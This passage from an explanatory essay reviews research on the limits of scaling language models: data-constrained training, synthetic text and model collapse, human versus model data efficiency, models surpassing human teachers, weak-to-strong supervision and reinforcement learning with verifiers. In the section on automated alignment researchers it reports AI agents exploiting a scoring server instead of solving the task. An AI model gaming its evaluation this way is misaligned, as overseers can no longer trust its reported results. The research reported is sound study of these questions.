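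They also cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that a model's ability can appear to jump suddenly because of how researchers score a test, even if its accuracy on single tokens improves steadily. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right 50% of the time, independently of the others, the model answers correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

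Advocates of scaling could repair the strong claim by predicting the loss at which a specific ability will appear. Until they can do that reliably, nobody can tell what developers would miss by running out of data. The missing 0.075 reduction in loss might improve only stylistic detail, or it might bring much of what Branwen expected from the last fractions of a bit, such as the ability to reason about unfamiliar situations.

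### More computation on the same text

The computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite in the 2025 paper discussed below. An obvious response is to train on the same text several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what the extra passes are worth by training more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One of their largest models made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens. To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced *D* in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of data:

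*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant, about 15 in their fit, that sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. Four passes are then worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original text. A sixteenfold increase would reduce Chinchilla's data part from 0.075 to about 0.027, but this estimate is rough because it combines fits from two different collections of text.

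Some models trained for 44 passes over their data got worse during training because they overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. The formula does not account for this. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that stronger regularization, a family of techniques that discourage memorisation, might prevent overfitting.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, more passes over the data and larger models eventually made the results worse, and the best loss was about 3.75. They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual level. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.

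Kim and colleagues got past that floor by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that making both the models and the ensembles ever larger would lower the floor to 3.17. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, a ratio called data efficiency. That figure is for an extrapolated limit, and the best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data efficiency of 3.75.

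These results show that the floor for a fixed text depends on the training method as well as the text. None of the methods required knowing how the finished models work. Ensembles and weight decay were already standard techniques, and the researchers found good settings by adjusting one at a time until no single change helped. But their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama. They expect similar gains at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation.

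Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it. They then gave more weight to the copies that contributed most to predicting text outside the training set. After 960 passes in total, the system was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as the standard baseline for this task. An ordinary ensemble with good settings had already reached about 10 times, so the new techniques account for a smaller share of the gain.

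Mandal and colleagues took inspiration from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry this out, so they used performance on held-out text in place of simplicity, and they chose the length of the cycles by experiment. The theory behind Solomonoff induction concerns learning in general and does not explain how their trained models represent language.

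Changing what a model has to predict can also help. Diffusion language models learn to restore hidden tokens throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), they learn more from repeated text than standard models do.

### Training on text that models write

Developers can also use computation to produce more training text. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which studied a sequence of models, each trained on the output of the one before. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) summarises the main result of that study, which is that the rare parts of the original data disappear over successive rounds.

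Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a certain turn of phrase. A random sample of a hundred sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample never sees the phrase, so its output is unlikely to contain it, and later models trained only on that output can't recover it. In a simple mathematical version, where each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero.

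Model collapse depends on discarding the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The loss rose from one round to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each new batch to them. More data alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

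The team also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², so the total stays below a fixed limit. Accumulation worked less well for one type of image generator, which still lost some variety and slowly got worse.

A model can avoid collapse without gaining anything from synthetic text. Experiments by Kim and colleagues in 2025 provide better evidence of a gain. They had a model of 300 million parameters write new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size and design on the mixture. The new model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the floor of 3.43 that they had estimated for a single model of any size.

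The data processing inequality does not rule out this gain, because, as Finzi and colleagues argued, a learner with limited time can still extract more from the same text. One proposed explanation is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much as an ensemble does.

Rewriting existing documents can also help. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing Llama model to rewrite each of their documents 32 times. Adding these versions to 200 million tokens of real text gave a data efficiency of 1.48. When they instead inserted explanations into each document of how its later parts follow from the earlier ones, they got 1.80. But the Llama model had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have entered the new text. The researchers have evidence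 that this does not explain the whole gain, but they did not train a rewriting model from scratch on the same limited data.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that paraphrasing training text worked better for small models with little data, while repeating it worked better for larger models with more data. No theory yet predicts how well a method will work on a particular collection of text, so developers have to use compute to find out.

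### The gap between human and machine learning

People learn from far less language than AI models do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the figure for English speakers lower, at under 100 million words. Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times his figure for a person.

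Patel considers three objections to the comparison, which omits much of what a person starts with and experiences. One is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining before birth. He replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, too small to hold the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning procedure that each brain uses during its lifetime.

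Another objection is that people also learn from their senses, which might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is necessary, but it is weaker evidence that people could do without rich experience of the world, since blind and deaf people still have their other senses.

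The remaining objection is that brains are larger, but Hoffmann's formula limits how much data a larger model can save by learning more from each token. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and calculates that even a model of unlimited size could cut the data needed only by a factor of about ten. With the corrected constants, such a model could match Chinchilla's loss using about 190 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of what Chinchilla needed.

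That limit assumes ordinary training, and the experiments with ensembles and repeated passes show that other methods can do better. But these gains are small compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people. If people need 50,000 times less data than models, and the 12.9-fold gain from *q0* carried over in full to the largest training runs, the remaining gap would still be almost 4,000-fold.

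The gap is smaller for some abilities than for others. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that early entries could not handle simple questions that children can answer by age two. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* reports that the best models have more recently come close to human performance on grammar with a comparable number of words. Knowledge of meaning and of the world seems harder to learn from so little text. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge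 than models trained on synthetic text.

Developers may not need to close the gap to build very capable systems. Patel points out that they can spread the cost of one wasteful training run over billions of uses, whereas every person has to learn separately. The inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's whole previous life counts as practice, he says, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data.

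Closing the gap might require insight into how people learn. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that one aim of BabyLM is to reverse-engineer human learning and identify what makes it efficient. But much of the success so far has come from general changes to training. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, with a rule that changed which words to hide as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction.

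Trial and error is also well suited to this problem, because loss on unseen text gives a quick score for each new idea and experiments on small collections take little computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, even the 960-pass run in *q0* used tens of thousands of times less computation than Llama's training. Evolution produced a far more efficient learner by blind search, although developers may be unable to run a comparable search. The published gains since 2023 suggest that the next few improvements will come from trial and error. They are too small to show whether it can supply the remaining factor of thousands, and some methods that succeed on 100 million tokens may fail on trillions.

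## Experiments with learners trained on human examples

Even with unlimited text, a model that learns by predicting what people write might become no better than those people. More computation would then only produce a more exact copy of them, as Chalmers expected of brain emulation. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* responds to the common claim that human knowledge and intelligence limit language models because the training text comes from humans.

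### Why imitation seems to have a ceiling

In pretraining, the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question get it right and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 would be right more often, but its loss would be 1.10 bits. Training therefore pushes the model towards making the mistake as often as people do.

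Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this intuition into a proof. They considered *k* experts, each equally likely to respond to any input, and a learner with unlimited data that copies them perfectly. The learner's answers are then a mixture of the experts' answers, so its expected score *R* is the average of theirs:

*R*(learner) = [*R*(expert 1) + … + *R*(expert *k*)] / *k* ≤ *R*(best expert)

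If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the learner scores 60. The proof does not depend on the learner's size, so scaling cannot help a learner that meets these assumptions.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that learning to predict human text can require more than human ability, because predicting what someone wrote can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factor the product to predict them. Scientists report results after running an experiment, while a model has to predict the results without running it. Predicting a person's mistakes can also take more skill than making them.

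Reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Some rejected the further claim that the task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly. They also pointed out that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss a real system will reach.

Factoring shows how large that difference can be. A model that cannot factor needs about 160 bits to predict a 50-digit prime. But if such a prime appears only once in a billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by less than 0.0000002 bits per token. Almost any other improvement available to gradient descent would lower the loss more.

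In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the related question of whether a model forecasts a news event better directly or by writing out how a person would reason about it and taking the conclusion from that. If writing out the reasoning works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. Such a model would probably stay closer to the human level than one that had worked out its own way of forecasting.

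Language models passed people at next-token prediction some time ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. People were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than average. Counting only whole words narrowed the gap considerably, so part of it came from tokens that were odd fragments of words. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated the probabilities people assign to tokens.

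These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.7 bits per character that Branwen used for human performance. They support Yudkowsky's claim about the objective, but GPT-3 was still worse than people at many tasks despite predicting better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may be poor at planning, and that models may have done better in this comparison because they store more general knowledge.

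Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with Zhang's proof because the argument concerns what a model may have to know, while the proof concerns the quality of what it writes. A model that can predict exactly which mistakes people make will also reproduce those mistakes if it only continues their text. To get better work from it, developers have to use or train it differently.

### Averaging out errors

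The simplest way to do better than each teacher in a group is to take their majority vote. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five people the figure is 83.7%. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more people who make those mistakes doesn't improve it.

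A setting called temperature, written *τ*, makes this kind of vote possible in a language model. Software normally chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model trained on the games of many chess players gives the best move a probability of 40% and two blunders 30% each. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 47% of the time, at 0.1 about 90%, and close to zero almost always. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the move those players would have favoured most often, instead of imitating one of them at random.

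Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models of 50 million parameters, trained on games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. The models read the moves as text and never received the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. To measure each model's strength, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels.

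At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. A 450-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Neither model beat its best teachers at a temperature of 1, as the proof predicts. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. Much of the gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

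A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players disagree less, so voting has fewer individual errors to remove. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied, but the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred many times, mostly openings and endgames. They also did not test the explanation by changing variety while holding skill fixed.

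If the explanation is right, averaging helps most when the teachers are weak and stops helping as they improve. Language models may have a similar problem when they learn from or vote with each other, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models become more similar as they become more capable. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of any human expert.

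### Choosing and combining experts

A model can also surpass its teachers by learning whom to copy on each subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. Across both subjects, each expert is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text exactly is right 84% of the time on each subject. The model doesn't need a low temperature, because the proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond, which isn't true here.

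Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, compared this route with averaging in an invented world of people, places and facts, which no model could have seen in pretraining. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. In the test of averaging, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. A small model trained on 100 such experts still answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts were usually wrong, but their errors differed, so the right answer was often the most common.

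To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had each expert know only some areas. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, provided they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. Selection can therefore work even when most people share a misconception, as long as the people who know better write most of the text on that subject.

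In the hardest test, the model had to combine knowledge that no single expert had. One expert might know where an inventor was born, and another might know which country that town is in. The model had to name the inventor's country of birth, after seeing examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. With all 80,000 examples, a model with 1 billion parameters got 34% of the new questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because once the model had named the town, it only needed to recall what the right expert knew about it.

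Abreu and colleagues report that larger models did little better at this task in preliminary tests, which fits earlier findings they cite. More computation may therefore be a slow way to get a model to combine facts without writing out its reasoning, although using computation to write out the reasoning helped immediately. Their experiments used small models and a single kind of question, so they are weak evidence about how well today's leading systems combine ideas.

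Whether imitation has a cap depends on what "human level" means. A model can exceed the best single person by averaging, choosing among or combining human examples, and its breadth of knowledge makes this fairly easy. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a model can exceed everything that people collectively know and can do. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out skill discovery, where a model would acquire an ability that its sources lack.

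### Strong students with weak supervisors

A model may also have abilities that its ordinary output does not show, and developers may have to bring them out using a supervisor weaker than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers for a task and had it answer new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those flawed answers, meaning they trained it further on this smaller set of examples. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling for comparison.

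Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the widest gap |
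| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels, though a large gap remained |

The largest students were from the GPT-4 family, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the weakest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining has already given the student most of the skill, and the supervisor's weak answers mainly show it which task to do.

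With unlimited data, the student should learn to copy its supervisor exactly, errors included, which would bring the PGR to zero. In the experiments, students picked up some of these errors during training. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required knowing the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

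These experiments show that a student that is already more capable than its supervisor can perform above the supervisor's level. They provide less evidence about abilities beyond the human level, because the pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. They add that a future model may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated the errors of small models, since it will have been trained on so much human writing.

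### What later work found

Theorists have since tried to explain why the student wins. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a result from Charikar and colleagues that links the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − *ε*)

Here *ε* is a remainder that depends on the setting. Disagreement helps only when it is larger than *ε*, so a student that simply adds its own mistakes is not guaranteed to improve.

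The cause of useful disagreement is still disputed. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: greater student capacity, stronger regularization of the student, and stopping training before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. It examines another possible cause, the number of examples the supervisor labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

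Supervision can still fail when its errors follow a pattern, because a student cannot average away a mistake that its supervisor makes consistently. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a misleading feature tends to accompany the right answer, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still tend to do worse than models trained on correct answers. Weak labels that are confidently wrong do the most harm when the new questions differ from the old ones.

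A model can sometimes be trained without a supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere had a model label examples, looked for a set of labels that fitted together well, and trained the model on them. This training matched training on correct labels in tests of mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness. On tasks where the models were already far better than people, it worked clearly better than training on human labels. On average, a chatbot built this way matched one trained with professional human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and coding. The method can draw out an ability that pretraining has already produced, but it leaves open where a new ability would come from.

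Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods for a small pair of models and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The best method also achieved 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but a second method made the coding results worse.

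Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that one of the agents' methods made almost no difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The improvement was half a point, within the range of chance. They suspect they didn't get a clear enough signal of the model's own preferences, and they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

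The agents also relied on a server that held the correct answers, which a supervisor of superhuman work would lack. They could submit predictions to it as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Some agents exploited the setup instead of solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. The experiment shows that computation can find better training methods when a reliable score exists, but not how to find them when nobody knows the right answers.

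### Paid experts and grading rubrics

Scaling may also depend on more human insight than its advocates admit. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, much of it commissioned. For each skill, developers pay hundreds of experts or more to produce example solutions, explain their reasoning and write grading criteria. The jobs can be as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files or drafting the legal reviews that precede a merger. According to Patel, the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year.

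Patel also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag behind the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers through a public service, but they cannot copy its training tricks that way, so data must be driving most of the progress. This evidence is indirect, and a leading model's answers also reflect its developers' training methods, so a competitor who trains on them benefits from both the data and the methods.

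Even if Patel is right, the use of paid experts does not show that designers must understand an ability to build it. A lawyer who writes an example contract supplies knowledge of contracts but needs no theory of how minds produce them. The developers who hire the lawyer may understand neither contracts nor the thinking behind them. This approach requires someone to know the subject, which is a much weaker requirement than insight into intelligence.

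It could still limit what the system learns. Demonstrations show only what experts can do. A model may average out their individual slips and choose the best expert for each case, but it will tend to inherit any error that the profession shares. Rubrics are less restrictive, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. But a fixed rubric rewards only what its writer thought to include. If a model found a better way to structure a merger that no lawyer had considered, it might get no credit, or even lose points for departing from normal practice.

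The need for experts also makes progress depend on more than computation. Developers can hire hundreds of accountants, but they would find far fewer experts in a rare skill and none in a skill that does not exist yet. The results on unsupervised elicitation suggest that developers can do without some of this labour when the model has already learned the ability in pretraining. The results are less encouraging for mathematics and coding, where the chatbot trained without human labels did worse.

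Patel argues that demonstrations matter even when a verifier can score the results, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but a model that solves it once in a billion tries will almost certainly have none. Expert examples can raise the success rate enough for training to begin.

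## Experiments with learners trained on the results of their own attempts

A system can sometimes learn without any expert examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, which makes this one of the clearest comparisons between learning from people and learning from results.

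### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win. Before every move, a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, favouring moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. The result is a new set of move probabilities, *π*, which usually picks out stronger moves than the network does alone. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to lower this loss:

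*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The squared term penalises errors in predicting the winner, the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last term penalises large parameters to prevent overfitting. A better network makes the next search stronger, so each round of games gives the network a better target to match.

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves and who would win their games, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm, but with human games and hand-made features.

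The designers supplied the rules, the search procedure, the network's design and the win signal, but no human games, opening theory or account of what makes a position good. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer previously unknown variants. It learned only late in training to read "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn early.

Knowing how to design the learner still mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, and that merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Much of the program's strength also came from computation during play. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone.

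Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A computer can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine who won each one. In self-play the opponents are equally strong, so one side wins even when both play badly, and the program always has some success to learn from. A language model attempting a hard proof may fail every time and have no success to learn from.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

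For language models, the usual procedure has five steps:

1. The training program picks a problem with a result it can check, such as a calculation with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. A verifier gives each attempt a score, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
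5. Gradient descent makes the attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Nobody marks which lines of a solution were useful, so a correct attempt also reinforces its wasted steps, and only repetition over many problems separates useful steps from wasted ones. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

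The model therefore needs some chance of success at the start. If it solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is one in a billion, the model would need about a billion attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million scripted puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer opens. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the scripted games showed the switch from key to hammer, then rewarded the models for escaping the room.

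When the scripted player switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept working on ordinary chests.

The expected number of groups with at least one winning use of the hammer predicted which runs would succeed. Runs with an expected 35 or so such groups had even odds of success, those with 10 had a one in ten chance, and those with 80 had a nine in ten chance. By this count, the runs at 1 in 232 had failed for lack of training, and when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave them four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 succeeded. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds. In this small world, more computation can replace a hint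 from the designers, but the amount needed rises as the right action gets rarer. The threshold of 35 is unlikely to hold elsewhere, since changes to the training recipe moved it even within this world.

Partial credit can help when a model rarely succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time, and rewarding only complete success failed to teach it. Rewarding progress along the way raised the rate to nearly 50%. But this brings back some human insight into the task, because someone has to know what counts as progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, to help models get past problems on which every attempt fails.

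### The dispute over the base model

If training only reinforces attempts that a model already makes, the trained model may solve only problems that the original could have solved with more tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, with *k* up to 1,024. They also tested programming and problems with images.

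The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at *k* = 128. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems kept out of training show the pattern developing:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
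|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 with enough attempts. A trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model that learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts *k*.

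Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between language models and Go to the number of possible outputs. A language model has so many that random exploration would almost never succeed, so reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model. Pretraining makes success possible, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model would have written without reinforcement learning.

Later experiments found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

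These results are less damaging to reinforcement learning than they may appear. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so pass@*k* measures what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. Having 256 attempts helps only a person who can pick out a correct one. Someone who sees a single answer benefits a great deal when the success rate rises from 10% to 28%.

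The best-known opposing result comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), according to the summary by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Liu's team reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

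Longer training alone cannot explain the disagreement, because pass@256 in Yue's experiments fell as training went on. The ProRL team also stabilized training with measures including periodic resets and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. But when Yue and colleagues tried a similar penalty by itself, it lowered pass@128. The difference may come from the combination of measures, the mix of tasks or the model.

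Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that total scores hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tracked the problems that the base model had failed all 256 times it tried. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. On two hard benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

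Their explanation is that most of standard training goes to problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed within 256, so more practice can't raise pass@256 on that problem. It can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems where attempts almost always fail. They scored failures −1 without subtracting the group average, so even a group of attempts with no successes pushed the model away from its wrong answers.

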